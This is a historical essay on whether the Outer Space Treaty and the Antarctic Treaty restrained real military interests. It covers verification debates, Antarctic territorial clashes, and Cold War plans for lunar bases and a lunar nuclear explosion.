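The Outer Space Treaty gives no government the right to inspect a satellite, and critics reasonably ask why signing it should have changed either side's expectations of the other. The omission was deliberate. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) recounts that Eisenhower demanded verification when he proposed a ban in 1960. Two years later, a secret committee of officials advised Kennedy to oppose any ban without it, but also worried that foreign inspectors would learn too much about American spy satellites.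 Kennedy asked in July 1962 whether the United States really had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and eventually decided that a ban without it was better than none.

A Soviet diplomat told the State Department official Raymond Garthoff in September 1963 that the Soviets had also been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington wouldn't insist on it, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban. The UN General Assembly resolution that followed in October, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), "welcomes" both governments' stated intention not to station nuclear weapons in space and calls on other states to refrain as well. The United States had no working means of checking for a warhead in orbit. Engineers planned a satellite inspector that might have carried a detector for nuclear material, but Porteous notes that it lost its funding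 during the Vietnam War and never flew.

The Secure World Foundation argues that restraint by both sides loses its effect if nobody calls out violations. In its view, the Outer Space Treaty did little to keep space from becoming contested because the major powers preferred freedom of action to enforcement. The economist Robert Aumann raised a more basic difficulty, which is that each player in a stag hunt wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. A government that plans to build weapons has every reason to promise that it won't, so its promise seems to be no evidence of what it will do.

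Baliga and Sjöström showed that, in theory, governments can avoid an arms race driven by mutual suspicion if they exchange messages before deciding whether to build. Their model has very tough governments that will build regardless, normal ones that build only if they are nearly sure the rival will, and fairly tough ones in between that mainly want to avoid an unwelcome surprise. Normal governments send a friendly message, and so do very tough ones, dishonestly. Fairly tough governments send a hostile message because it makes the rival's response predictable. Neither side builds after two hostile messages, and both build after one hostile and one friendly message. After two friendly messages, normal governments don't build. The rival may be a very tough government that lied, but it can't be a fairly tough one, so the remaining uncertainty is too small to start a spiral. If very tough governments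 are rare enough, the messages reduce the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero.

Real diplomacy doesn't follow this model very closely. The model shows only that unenforced promises can sometimes work, and its result depends on determined builders being rare. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban. They also cite the 1935 naval agreement with Britain, which Adolf Hitler signed without intending to respect.

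Signing a treaty lowers a rival's suspicion only if a government that plans to cheat is less likely to sign than one that does not. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Moscow means to build an orbital bomb. A Soviet government with no such plan would certainly sign a ban, while one with the plan would have a 50 percent chance of signing. Once Moscow signs, Washington's estimate falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent, which is below the threshold of one third. If a government that meant to cheat would always sign, the estimate would stay at 40 percent.

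The selection effect supports this case, because if states mostly sign bans they expect to keep, a rival can learn something valuable from a signature. The Soviet evidence is mixed. In October 1962 the Soviet government refused to discuss banning bombs in orbit unless the United States also gave up its bases in Europe and Asia. It therefore passed up the first chance to make an empty promise, although fear of inspection may have influenced the refusal. When it accepted a ban eleven months later, its engineers were already developing a missile whose warhead would travel partway around the Earth in orbit. American officials who took the promise as a sign that Soviet interest had ended would have been wrong.

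They also accepted it because they thought any undetected cheating would be too small to matter much. Cyrus Vance, a senior official in the Johnson administration, told the Senate that the Soviets could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without American knowledge, but that so few would not be a significant threat, according to Buono. One of Kennedy's advisers had set the threshold for worry at 100 to 500 objects in orbit. In the game above, if secret cheating could inflict a loss of only 1 instead of 5, a government does better by not building, however likely it thinks the cheating is, so it doesn't need to verify that there are no bombs at all.

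This answers the objection about inspection but creates a problem for the defense. A few bombs in orbit mattered little because each side already had so many missiles on the ground and at sea. If a few hundred more would have mattered little for the same reason, the loss from falling behind was never close to 5, and neither side had much conditional interest for a treaty to restrain.

### What would decide the argument

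This case depends heavily on whether live programs existed. A government with funded hardware could have deployed a weapon within a few years if alarmed, and its rival had some reason to fear that it would. If a project never got beyond a paper study, defenders of the case need evidence that fear could have revived it. The Space Review hints that fear alone could motivate a treaty. It reports that Johnson's intelligence services wrongly told him the Soviets were on course to reach the Moon, so he offered a deal in which both sides gave up the military and territorial prizes in advance.

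The value of a ban also depended on where the competition went instead. According to Buono, Wheeler assured the Senate that the space treaty would probably double American efforts in permitted fields such as reconnaissance and anti-satellite research. The title of a Wilson Center working paper on the later missile talks, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, describes the general danger. A ban did little more than change the form of the competition if the two militaries spent the same money on equally dangerous weapons, but the diversion was a gain if the substitutes were safer or slower to provoke a response.

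The key remaining question is whether the bans held when interest returned. In January 1968 an article in The Harvard Crimson warned that political restraint often fails once the technical barriers are gone, and that this might soon happen with nuclear weapons in orbit. Buono estimates that the American policy of restraint in space lasted only about a dozen years, so later governments did reconsider weapons their predecessors had rejected.

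## Military activity and rival claims in Antarctica before 1959

Of the three treaties, the Antarctic Treaty imposed the broadest ban on military activity. In the sixteen years before it, countries built bases in Antarctica, sent squadrons of warships, tore down one another's huts and once opened fire. Nearly all of this came from a dispute over who owned the land, and very little from plans to use the land in a war. The treaty also banned nuclear explosions, which nobody had set off in Antarctica but which several governments feared.

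### The quarrel over the Antarctic Peninsula

Britain claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent nearest South America, in 1908. The decree accidentally included part of Patagonia, an error Britain corrected in 1917. During the Second World War, Chile and Argentina made claims that overlapped with Britain's and with each other's. In *Frozen Empires*, the historian Adrian Howkins (2008) traces the quarrel to British imperialism and South American nationalism more than to the Cold War, in which all three countries were nominally on the same side.

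Britain's wartime answer was Operation Tabarin, a secret expedition of fourteen men that sailed under naval command in late 1943. It set up bases on Deception Island and at Port Lockroy in February 1944, and at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, a year later. There was some military reason for the expedition, since a German raider had captured a Norwegian whaling fleet in Antarctic waters in January 1941 and Deception Island has a fine natural harbor. Fourteen men could hardly have fought off a warship, but they could sell stamps, record the weather and make it harder for Argentina to argue that nobody governed the area.

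Argentina and Chile each sent naval expeditions in the summers of 1946–47 and 1947–48, and Britain protested in diplomatic notes reprinted in *Antarctic Claims*. In February 1948 Gabriel González Videla of Chile became the first head of state to visit Antarctica, where he opened a base and spoke of defending Chilean territory as far as the South Pole. That same month Argentina sent two cruisers and six destroyers south, and Britain sent a cruiser.

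On January 18, 1949, the three governments told one another that they foresaw no need to send warships south of 60 degrees south that summer, apart from customary movements. They gave up no territory, and Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin assured Parliament that British sovereignty was unaffected, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 February 1949 vol 460 cc1656-7* (1949). The Foreign Office later cited the "satisfactory result" when it announced an extension to a second summer, according to *Antarctic Agreement* (1949), a newspaper report in Papers Past. The governments then renewed the declaration each year.

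This declaratory ban is better evidence of restraint than much of the later treaty, because all three governments had the ships and Argentina had just used its own. But the declaration covered only warships and exempted routine voyages. When a member of Parliament asked in February 1951 whether Chile had broken it, a minister replied that the Chilean naval force was within its terms and treated reports of new shore bases as a separate question, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 12 February 1951 vol 484 cc28-9* (1951).

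The worst incidents happened on shore. On February 1, 1952, the survey ship *John Biscoe* landed a civilian party at Hope Bay to re-establish the British base there. Argentines already there fired a machine gun over the men's heads and forced them back aboard. History Today's *A Cold War* recounts that Sir Miles Clifford, the governor of the Falkland Islands, cabled London that "this presumably constitutes an act of war". Argentina quickly said that its commander had acted in error and that it had corrected his instructions, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 February 1952 vol 496 c21W* (1952). Clifford sailed south with Royal Marines anyway, and the British party landed.

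A year later, in February 1953, a British frigate landed marines on Deception Island, where they arrested two Argentines and dismantled an Argentine hut and an empty Chilean one. Britain released the two men on February 18. Argentina sent several ships to protect its remaining base on the island, and its Lincoln bombers flew over the area, according to WordDisk's online encyclopedia entry *Deception Island incident*. The marines left in April without settling the dispute. By the end of 1954 the Argentine navy had reopened a base and Chile had rebuilt its own.

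Nobody died in either clash, partly through luck. Howkins finds that the dispute threatened to turn violent several times and that wider diplomatic concerns "just about" prevented a fight. A fight could also have drawn in the United States. Under the 1947 pact described in *The Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*, an armed attack on one American state counted as an attack on all of them, and the area it covered ran from pole to pole. If the marines had killed the two Argentines, Buenos Aires could have asked Washington to take its side against Britain. Washington would surely have looked for a way out, but it had good reason to want the quarrel settled.

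The quarrel had cooled before 1959, which weakens the case that the treaty prevented a war. Britain tried to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but neither opponent would accept the court's jurisdiction. Juan Perón, the Argentine president who had pushed his country's claim hardest, fell from power that year. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research program, twelve countries worked in Antarctica. According to Howkins, the program's results helped convince British officials that the peninsula wasn't worth the cost of an exclusive claim, and they set out to keep their influence through an international arrangement instead.

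The dispute over claims had cooled but could have revived, and the treaty removed one of the main things that had kept it going. Before 1959 a hut was evidence of ownership. A government that left a rival's hut standing risked weakening its own case, which is why marines crossed an ocean to pull down two small buildings. Article IV of the treaty left every claim as it was and provided that nothing done while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken one, so governments had much less reason to fight over huts. The treaty did restrain a real military activity, but mostly through its clause on sovereignty and only slightly through its ban on military measures.

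### Bases that the generals did not ask for

Operation Highjump is where one would expect to find evidence that anyone wanted Antarctica for war. The historian Dian Olson Belanger told the magazine editor Paul Hoversten, in *Operation Highjump*, that it was the largest naval expedition ever sent there. The U.S. Navy's *Report of Operation Highjump* (1947) lists thirteen ships, including an aircraft carrier and a submarine, and just over 4,700 sailors and marines. Most of the ships left port on December 2, 1946, and the flagship was home by mid-April 1947.

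The Navy went to Antarctica mainly to prepare for the Arctic, although some of its aims sound like the start of a military occupation. The force was to extend American sovereignty over as much of the continent as practicable, find out whether the United States could maintain bases there and look for sites. It was also to train crews and test equipment in the cold, and to work out how to build airfields on ice, "with particular attention" to using the technique later in Greenland. The interest in Greenland reflected American planners' worry about a Soviet attack over the North Pole. According to Belanger, the Navy had held an Arctic exercise in the summer of 1946, wanted more practice and went south because the northern winter was coming.

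The expedition sighted roughly 1.5 million square miles of the continent, nearly half of it previously unexplored. It was less successful as a rehearsal for occupying Antarctica. Ice forced the main group to leave two or three weeks early, before anyone could start building the planned airstrip for wheeled aircraft. Ice also began piling onto the submarine's deck, and an icebreaker towed it to open water. The crews built an emergency winter camp for 35 people but never manned it. Rear Admiral Richard Cruzen, who commanded the force, concluded that the Antarctic was not "strategically important" and probably would not become so in the near future. But he recommended returning every year because it was a good testing ground with few international complications. His superior at the Atlantic Fleet thought the Arctic would be better because it was much closer to American ports.

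Article I of the Antarctic Treaty bans military maneuvers, so it would have outlawed a second Highjump, at least as a military exercise. But the Navy had already cancelled a planned sequel in 1949 to save money. Admiral Richard Byrd, the famous polar aviator who was officer in charge of Highjump, argued for a larger American presence in Antarctica. The Arctic Institute credits his lobbying between 1945 and his death in 1957 with producing several government expeditions, some of which never sailed. His lobbying never led to a funded plan for a combat base.

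In *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*, Forrestal (1948) reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little strategic value in the Antarctic at the time but would not predict its future value. They worried mainly about Cape Horn. If a war closed the Panama Canal, ships moving between the American coasts would have to go around South America, where an enemy in control of the nearby Antarctic could threaten them. The Chiefs therefore wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of any scheme to govern the continent and opposed demilitarizing it.

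The Chiefs opposed a ban even though there was nothing in particular they wanted to do that it would forbid. They wanted to deny Antarctica to an enemy and preserve their own freedom to act there, and they feared setting a precedent for the Arctic, which mattered much more to them.

Civilian leaders were more concerned about cost. In January 1956 President Eisenhower asked what the country would gain from the expense of backing up a territorial claim. He said that before he bought a horse, he wanted to know what he would do with it "besides feed him". According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he limited the program to science and ruled out elaborate reconnaissance beyond what the scientists needed. The department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records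 that in June 1957 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, complained about what Antarctica would cost his department. He would probably have complained less if he had expected to put missiles or bombers there.

The arrival of Soviet scientists for the Geophysical Year changed the discussion. They built stations in the sector that Australia claimed and appeared likely to stay. According to a draft policy that Boggs (1957) circulated in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, the continent's strategic significance was remote, but the Soviet presence alarmed Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

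Geography explains much of this difference. Washington is about 14,300 kilometers from the South Pole and 11,500 from Hope Bay, while the first Soviet ICBM had a range of roughly 8,000. Moscow is even farther from the pole. Antarctica was therefore a very poor place for either country to base missiles aimed at the other. But Mirny, the main Soviet station, is only about 4,100 kilometers from Perth, so Australians had more reason than Americans to fear an attack from Antarctica, though nobody had evidence that Moscow was planning one.

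The National Security Council (1958) debated Antarctica's value on March 6, and the record of that meeting is the fullest account of American leaders' views on the question. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to demilitarize the continent. He admitted that everyone agreed there was no likelihood of military use in the immediate future, but he was thinking of the next twenty years or more, and he pointed out that nobody had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it. Eisenhower stressed that if the Soviets built a military base in Antarctica, only force could remove them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, replied that he doubted bases there were practicable at all.

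Burke nevertheless opposed the plan, because he distrusted Soviet promises and feared that Moscow would propose the same arrangement elsewhere. His objection shows how a military service may resist a harmless ban because it could lead to others. Eisenhower sided with Dulles, and preventing the military use of Antarctica became American policy.

Ryan Musto writes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019) that the United States led the treaty talks partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. Dulles's remarks are evidence of that fear, but not really of a belief that deployment might come soon. Musto also describes the treaty as freezing a demilitarized continent in place, which fits the 1958 discussion better. The United States had gone no further toward combat bases than looking at possible sites. The Soviet side is less certain, but the stations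 that worried Washington were scientific ones.

That comes close to codified disinterest. Dulles did care about Antarctic bases, but only because the Soviets might one day build one. Without a treaty, the United States would probably have kept watching the Soviet stations and matching them with its own, as the 1957 draft recommended "for a long time to come". The treaty gave it the right to inspect them instead. American observers first did so in the 1963–64 season and reported no violations. Inspection was a useful saving and may have helped prevent a scare, but it is hard to see an arms race that the treaty prevented.

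### Nuclear explosions

There is little evidence of an actual plan to test nuclear weapons in Antarctica, but more evidence that people worried about one. India tried to put Antarctica on the United Nations agenda in 1956, and the State Department papers that Boggs circulated attributed this largely to Indian concern that the continent might become an area of East-West tension and a nuclear testing site. Countries in the southern hemisphere worried about fallout on their side of the equator.

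Washington was ready to keep weapons tests out of Antarctica. The harder issue was "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those used to blast a harbor or dig a canal, because Washington wanted to leave room for them. The US Atomic Energy Commission had started Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop them, and in 1958 it proposed using several to excavate a harbor in Alaska. American diplomats argued that such explosions might one day help open up Antarctica to science.

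Argentina wanted to ban all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Americas Quarterly reports that the other southern delegations, including those of Australia, Chile, New Zealand and South Africa, were receptive, and that New Zealand added a ban on dispersing radioactive waste. The dispute nearly prevented an agreement before the United States gave in. The United States wanted a propaganda victory and wanted to keep Soviet missiles and communist China out of Antarctica more than it wanted the right to set off nuclear explosions there.

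The United States had argued to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and it gave that up for the sake of the treaty. The concession was small. Plowshare, its program for such explosions, had no Antarctic project to cancel and continued at home, setting off 27 nuclear explosions before the government ended it in 1977. The Limited Test Ban Treaty would have banned above-ground explosions in Antarctica four years later anyway, so the lasting effect of the Antarctic clause was to ban underground ones.

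### What the armed forces kept doing

The treaty allowed armed forces to keep operating in Antarctica, as American officials had intended. In January 1958 State Department officials met the Joint Chiefs to discuss what "demilitarization" should mean. Burke pointed out that anyone could easily convert an airfield to military use. General Clyde Eddleman suggested the term "non-militarization", so that the ban would cover only purely military purposes. Paul Daniels, the department's Antarctic negotiator, agreed, having already told the Chiefs that there was no intention of interfering with the kind of operations their forces were carrying out, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958).

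The Navy continued to supply American stations. William Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, describes how civilians gradually took over the direction of this work. The Defense Department complained in 1959 that it was committing men and money to programs outside its main interests. In 1960 the government gave the lead role in the scientific program to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, but a military commander remained the senior American representative in Antarctica. At the Defense Department's request, President Nixon moved the budget to the foundation in 1970, including the cost of military transport. The armed forces seem to have been glad to let another agency pay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they coveted Antarctica.

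The US Navy started up a nuclear reactor at McMurdo Station, the main American base in Antarctica, in March 1962, less than a year after the treaty took effect. This was legal because the treaty allows nuclear power. The reactor proved troublesome, and the Navy shut it down in 1972. It then spent several years shipping the remains back to the United States, along with thousands of tons of contaminated soil and rock. The treaty's waste clause, which New Zealand had proposed, therefore caused the Navy considerable work and expense, possibly more than the ban on fortifications did.

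### The Falklands War and dual-use stations

The dispute that had led to shots at Hope Bay became a war in 1982, when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and South Georgia. Both lie outside Antarctica, north of the treaty's boundary at 60 degrees south. On June 20 a British force took the surrender of an Argentine station on Southern Thule, an island only about 60 kilometers north of that boundary. Britain and Argentina also had stations farther south, on the Antarctic Peninsula, which they had disputed for forty years, but neither attacked the other's. That June both sent delegates to talks in Wellington on Antarctic minerals.

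Factors other than the treaty may help explain why Britain treated Thule and the peninsula differently, though they lay on opposite sides of the treaty's boundary. It was midwinter, British warships had more urgent work, and Argentina wanted the Falklands far more than Antarctic territory. But Britain also had less reason to evict Argentines from the peninsula than from Thule, because the treaty let them be there without prejudice to the British claim. In 1953, before the treaty and in peacetime, Britain had sent marines to remove two Argentines. The contrast is decent evidence that the treaty had changed how the two governments behaved in Antarctica, even when relations between them were at their worst.

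Current worries are about equipment with both scientific and military uses. A station that receives data from weather satellites can also help a military satellite network, and a research telescope can track an opponent's spacecraft. Muntean compares this with 1939, when American officials cited the development of polar aviation as one reason to consider claiming territory. An article from NDU Press (2024), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, is about how American forces might support their country's strategy in Antarctica in competition with China. The United States updated its Antarctic policy in May 2024 and stressed the monitoring of compliance.

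Inspectors can enter any station, but they can't tell from an antenna who will use the data. The treaty's distinction between military and peaceful activity is also unclear, since it allows military equipment for peaceful purposes, and the Americans have relied on that permission from the start. No government has openly put a combat base or a nuclear weapon on the continent, so in that sense the ban has held, but until recently no major power had much reason to test it. Satellites may change that, because a ground station near the pole can contact a satellite in polar orbit on most of its passes. Cruzen and Burke had no reason to consider this advantage when they judged Antarctica to be of little military use.

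## Plans for military bases and a nuclear explosion on the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty gave the Moon much the same rules as Antarctica, banning military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests. American commanders had seen little use for Antarctica, but between 1959 and 1961 the US Army and the US Air Force each planned a base on the Moon, and the Air Force also commissioned a study of setting off a nuclear explosion there. None of these projects went beyond planning and study.

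### Horizon, SR-183 and LUNEX

On March 20, 1959, Lieutenant General Arthur Trudeau, the Army's head of research, asked for a plan by mid-May for a lunar outpost. He had no extra money for it, so he left the Chief of Ordnance to find some. The Army called the resulting plan Project Horizon. Its first volume, the U.S. Army's *Summary and Supporting Considerations* (1959), is dated June 9.

The Army's outpost would be used to watch the Earth and space, relay communications, support exploration and, "if required", fight on the Moon. Two men would land in April 1965 and a construction crew of nine in July. By November 1966 twelve men would be living in buried metal tanks with nuclear reactors for power, and six of them would spend much of their time on maintenance and survival. This would take 149 launches of Saturn rockets, more than five a month, and the total would reach 229 by the end of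 1967. The Army also wanted a new launch site near the equator, in Brazil or on Christmas Island.

It put the cost at $6 billion over eight and a half years. That would allow about $26 million per launch, even if the base cost nothing. NASA's Apollo program later spent roughly $24 billion to land twelve men for short visits, according to the historian Dwayne Day's article *Nuking the site from orbit* in The Space Review.

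The planners admitted that the Moon's value for attack or defense was "a matter for conjecture at this time". A draft requirement enclosed with Trudeau's letter went only slightly further, suggesting that weapons on the Moon aimed at the Earth might prove feasible and desirable. The planners' main argument was that the United States had to get there first. Soviet broadcasts had promised that Soviet citizens would celebrate the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, in 1967, on the Moon. The U.S. Army feared that Moscow would then claim the Moon, or the best parts of it, and treat a later American landing as a hostile act. Horizon never reached its next step, a detailed plan that would have cost $5.4 million.

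The Air Force had begun its own study, SR-183, in 1958. Its unclassified title was the Lunar Observatory Study, and its classified title was the Military Lunar Base Program. *Soldiers, Spies and the Moon* (Richelson, 2014) describes the six phases in the study's April 1960 summary. The Air Force would send probes to the Moon from November 1964, put spacecraft into lunar orbit, make a soft landing, land a craft and bring it back, develop a crewed vehicle, and have a base operating in June 1969.

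The same summary mentions a "Lunar Based Earth Bombardment System". *The Air Force once proposed bombing Earth from the Moon* (Slayton, 2024) reports that it would have been accurate to within two to five nautical miles, which is close enough to destroy a city with a large warhead but not a hardened missile silo. The planners described an underground base for 21 people in some detail, but they thought a decision on the weapon could safely wait three or four years. Day paraphrases this as a plan to build the base and work out what to do with it later. The Air Force has released only the nine-page summary, and historians have never found a companion study, SR-192, on a lunar missile force, so some officers may have thought harder about the weapon than is evident from the surviving record.

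By the third plan, LUNEX, prestige had become the main argument. The Air Force Space Systems Division's *Lunar Expedition Plan* (1961) proposed landing three men on the Moon and returning them in late 1967, then setting up a permanent expedition in 1968. The planners wrote that doing this before the Soviets would "demonstrate conclusively" that the United States could win future competition in technology, and that no lesser feat in space would excite the entire world. The plan's opening summary gives no military use for the Moon.

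General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile and space work, later said of his division's 1958 push for a lunar mission, "We had no military arguments", according to *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, a chapter by the space historian John Logsdon. He said people had tried to think of things to do on the Moon for national security, but "nothing tangible ever came out of it". He had wanted a goal that would focus the space program and speed up technology with military uses closer to Earth. His account is unusually direct evidence of disinterest, although he was speaking with hindsight and some of his fellow officers did have military arguments.

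### A poor place to watch the Earth

The Air Force's own contractors undermined the first of those arguments, that the Moon would make a good lookout. In late March 1959, several industry teams working on SR-183 presented their results in Los Angeles. Edwin Hartman, NASA's representative in southern California, attended most of the briefings and took detailed notes, which Day's article uses. He found all the presentations "a little fantastic".

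A telescope on the Moon would show about a tenth as much detail on Earth as the same telescope in geosynchronous orbit, because the Moon is about ten times as far away. Republic Aviation calculated that a mirror 75 to 100 centimeters wide on the Moon could make out features on Earth about 300 meters across. North American Aviation said that finding a Soviet missile silo reliably would take a resolution of one meter, which on Republic's figures would require a mirror more than 200 meters wide. The five-meter telescope at Boeing's proposed base, as large as the biggest then on Earth, would have had a resolution of about 50 meters.

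Douglas concluded that an observer on the Moon couldn't see missile launches but that an infrared telescope in geosynchronous orbit could. The Air Force launched a satellite of that kind in the early 1970s. Douglas and Republic also dismissed the idea of using the Moon to intercept radio signals, though North American still listed it as a possible mission. Only half of the Earth is visible from the Moon at any moment, so the United States would have needed satellites anyway.

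In a September 1959 report, Boeing's engineers estimated that a satellite in Earth orbit would be five to ten times cheaper than an observatory on the Moon, according to The Space Review's *Boeing's early lunar base concept of 1959*. The estimate is more convincing because Boeing hoped for a lunar base contract and had good reason to play down the comparison.

### Striking back from the Moon

Because the case for observation looked weak, Republic decided that a retaliation base was the most promising mission, and Boeing and Douglas leaned toward the same conclusion. Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the Air Force had argued for one in a January 1958 speech, calling the Moon "a retaliation base of unequaled advantage".

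He argued that the Soviet Union couldn't destroy both the United States and a lunar base by surprise, because a Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour but would need two days or more to reach the Moon. If the Soviet Union fired at the Moon first, the United States would have at least two days' warning and could use its forces at home. If it struck the United States first, the lunar base would survive and fire back. The expectation of ruinous retaliation in either case was meant to deter the Soviet Union from attacking.

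But the warning would have been useful only if Washington recognized the attack. A Soviet rocket on its way to the Moon might have been carrying only a camera, and Washington could hardly have gone to war over every lunar probe. The warning also depended on the Soviets having no weapons on or near the Moon. Boushey's allies justified an American base largely by the danger of a Soviet one, and two rival bases could have attacked each other with far less notice.

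The two-day flight would also weaken retaliation from the Moon. Soviet missiles and bombers would have left their bases long before the American warheads arrived, so only cities and other fixed targets would remain. The threat to destroy Moscow two days after an attack might still deter one, since punishment doesn't have to be quick. But Soviet leaders could use those two days to empty their cities and to threaten further attacks unless Washington disarmed the warheads on the way. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke, whom Buono quotes in *The Province of All Mankind*, also pointed out that missiles from the Moon would be easier to detect and would give defenders longer to prepare.

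Boushey also argued that launching a warhead from the Moon to the Earth takes only a fifth or a sixth of the energy needed to send one the other way. The true figure is closer to a twentieth, because a rocket needs about a fifth of the speed to escape the Moon that it needs to escape the Earth, and energy rises with the square of speed. But a rocket would first have to carry the missile to the Moon. By the U.S. Army's figures, its larger Saturn rocket could land 6,000 pounds there on a direct flight, so even a small missile would probably have used up most of a launch, not counting the equipment to dig a silo or supplies for a crew. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, asked why anyone would fire from 240,000 miles away when every likely target lay within 5,000 miles of a missile site on Earth.

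Boushey wanted a force that could survive a surprise attack, and the Navy was about to deploy one in its Polaris submarines, whose missiles could strike within minutes of an order. By 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines. The Air Force could never have kept more than a few missiles on the Moon, according to The Space Review. Simon Ramo, who ran a leading missile engineering firm, observed that outer space was new but "so is the bottom of the ocean", and that a place's newness was no reason to put the retaliatory force there.

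Experts on surviving a first strike gave almost no attention to lunar missile bases. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's main think tank, were writing at length about how to protect nuclear forces, but Day finds no mention of such bases in that literature. *Strategy in the Missile Age*, the 1959 book by RAND's Bernard Brodie, doesn't mention them. Some of Boushey's fellow advocates extended the high-ground argument beyond the Moon. In March 1958 Lieutenant General Donald Putt told Congress that the Moon was only a first step toward stations on more distant planets, from which the United States might control the Moon.

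### A nuclear explosion on the Moon

The physicist Leonard Reiffel, of the Armour Research Foundation in Chicago, led the study of a nuclear explosion on the Moon. *A Study of Lunar Research Flights* (Reiffel, 1959), whose bland title was meant to hide its subject, gave scientific, military and political motives for the explosion. The military would learn about conditions in space, how to detect secret nuclear tests there and how well nuclear weapons would work in a space war. Politically, the explosion would demonstrate the technology of the country that carried it out.

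The published volume deals mostly with the science. Reiffel's team, which included the young astronomer Carl Sagan, imagined landing up to three identical packages of instruments on the Moon before the blast, but did not design them. The instruments would record shock waves in the Moon's interior, while telescopes on Earth studied the light of the explosion to find out what the surface was made of. But many of the measurements didn't need a bomb, as Reiffel acknowledged, and some needed only one package or none. The team also warned of radioactive contamination and of a "considerable negative reaction" abroad unless somebody prepared world opinion first.

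Decades later, Reiffel said the main aim had been to impress the world with American prowess. According to Richelson, Reiffel recalled that the Air Force ended the project when its leaders decided the risks outweighed the benefits. This is one participant's memory, but it fits what he wrote in 1959. The explosion made little sense as a way to impress the world if it was likely to disgust people.

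No treaty prohibited a nuclear explosion on the Moon when the Air Force gave up its plan for one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned such explosions in 1963. Because the ban applied whatever the purpose, it also ruled out a proposal by Boeing's engineers to set off a bomb of one to ten kilotons on the Moon and use the shock wave to look for a core. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore added little on lunar explosions. It also prohibited all other weapons tests on the Moon, but none of these studies proposed a program of such tests.

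### What ended the plans for a base

The creation of NASA in 1958 was the first setback for the military's plans for the Moon. President Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to lead in space and gave NASA responsibility for human spaceflight. In mid-1959, around the time the Army finished Horizon, NASA's planners chose a Moon landing as their goal after Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space. Logsdon stresses that they chose it on technical grounds, almost two years before Kennedy made it national policy. Wernher von Braun's rocket team, which had worked on Horizon, soon moved from the Army to NASA.

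Eisenhower was also skeptical of the military schemes, and Buono finds that lunar bases never got past preliminary investigation under him. Kennedy's election raised the Air Force's hopes, but on May 25, 1961, he committed the country to a lunar landing under NASA, with no military base. The Air Force proposed LUNEX four days later, at a cost of $7.5 billion, according to Popular Science's *LUNEX*. Washington already had a lunar program and did not need another.

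There is little evidence for the common claim that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, killed the lunar base through cost analysis. Day calls it the most likely explanation but has no document to prove it, and McNamara had been in office for only four months when Kennedy gave the lunar mission to NASA. McNamara's analysts did help end the Dyna-Soar space plane in 1963, after the government had spent $400 million on it. The lunar base, which in Buono's account "wasted away in neglect", had no comparable budget to cut.

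Politics also hurt the Air Force's plans. *The Air Force in Space, Fiscal Year 1962* (1966), an originally secret official history by the USAF Historical Division Liaison Office, identifies two main obstacles to a larger military space program. One was skepticism among senior defense officials. John Rubel, a deputy director of Pentagon research, said in 1962 that he and his colleagues could not define a military mission for a man in space. The other was the public commitment to "space for peace", a slogan that Schriever told a Senate subcommittee in July 1961 had inhibited the Air Force.

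The Soviet Union briefly helped Schriever's case when it kept a cosmonaut in orbit for a day that August, and Congress began to ask whether NASA's share of the work was too large. Congress lost interest in the question after John Glenn orbited the Earth for NASA in February 1962. In fiscal year 1963, NASA's budget was $3.62 billion, while the Pentagon had $1.57 billion for space.

Schriever's complaint is good evidence that a public promise can weaken a weapon's supporters, as defenders of the treaties argue. But the promise was American policy, made years before the treaty, and his complaint concerned military space programs in general. The plan for a lunar base would probably have failed even without that promise, because the base had no clear mission, its planners had underestimated its cost, and satellites and submarines did its proposed jobs better. On the American side, then, Article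 IV recorded a decision about lunar bases made about six years earlier.

The Soviet side leaves a little more room for doubt. Putt had argued that the United States shouldn't let another country establish a military capability on the Moon first, so his interest depended almost entirely on what other countries might do. In April 1963 the CIA estimated the odds at better than even that Moscow was trying to win the race to the Moon, but acknowledged that its goals might be more modest. When the two governments signed the treaty in January 1967, neither knew who would land first. A Soviet outpost might well have revived the American plans, however weak the military case for them. The treaty gave both sides some protection against that while requiring them to give up almost nothing.

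### Lunar bases planned today

The United States and China, both parties to the treaty, now plan to keep people on the Moon. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for an American landing by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and plans to build a research station with Russia near the lunar south pole in the following years.

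In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. He warned in the directive that the first country to put one there could declare a "keep-out zone" and hamper American plans. In 1959 the Army's planners for Project Horizon had expected much the same of the Soviet Union if it reached the Moon first.

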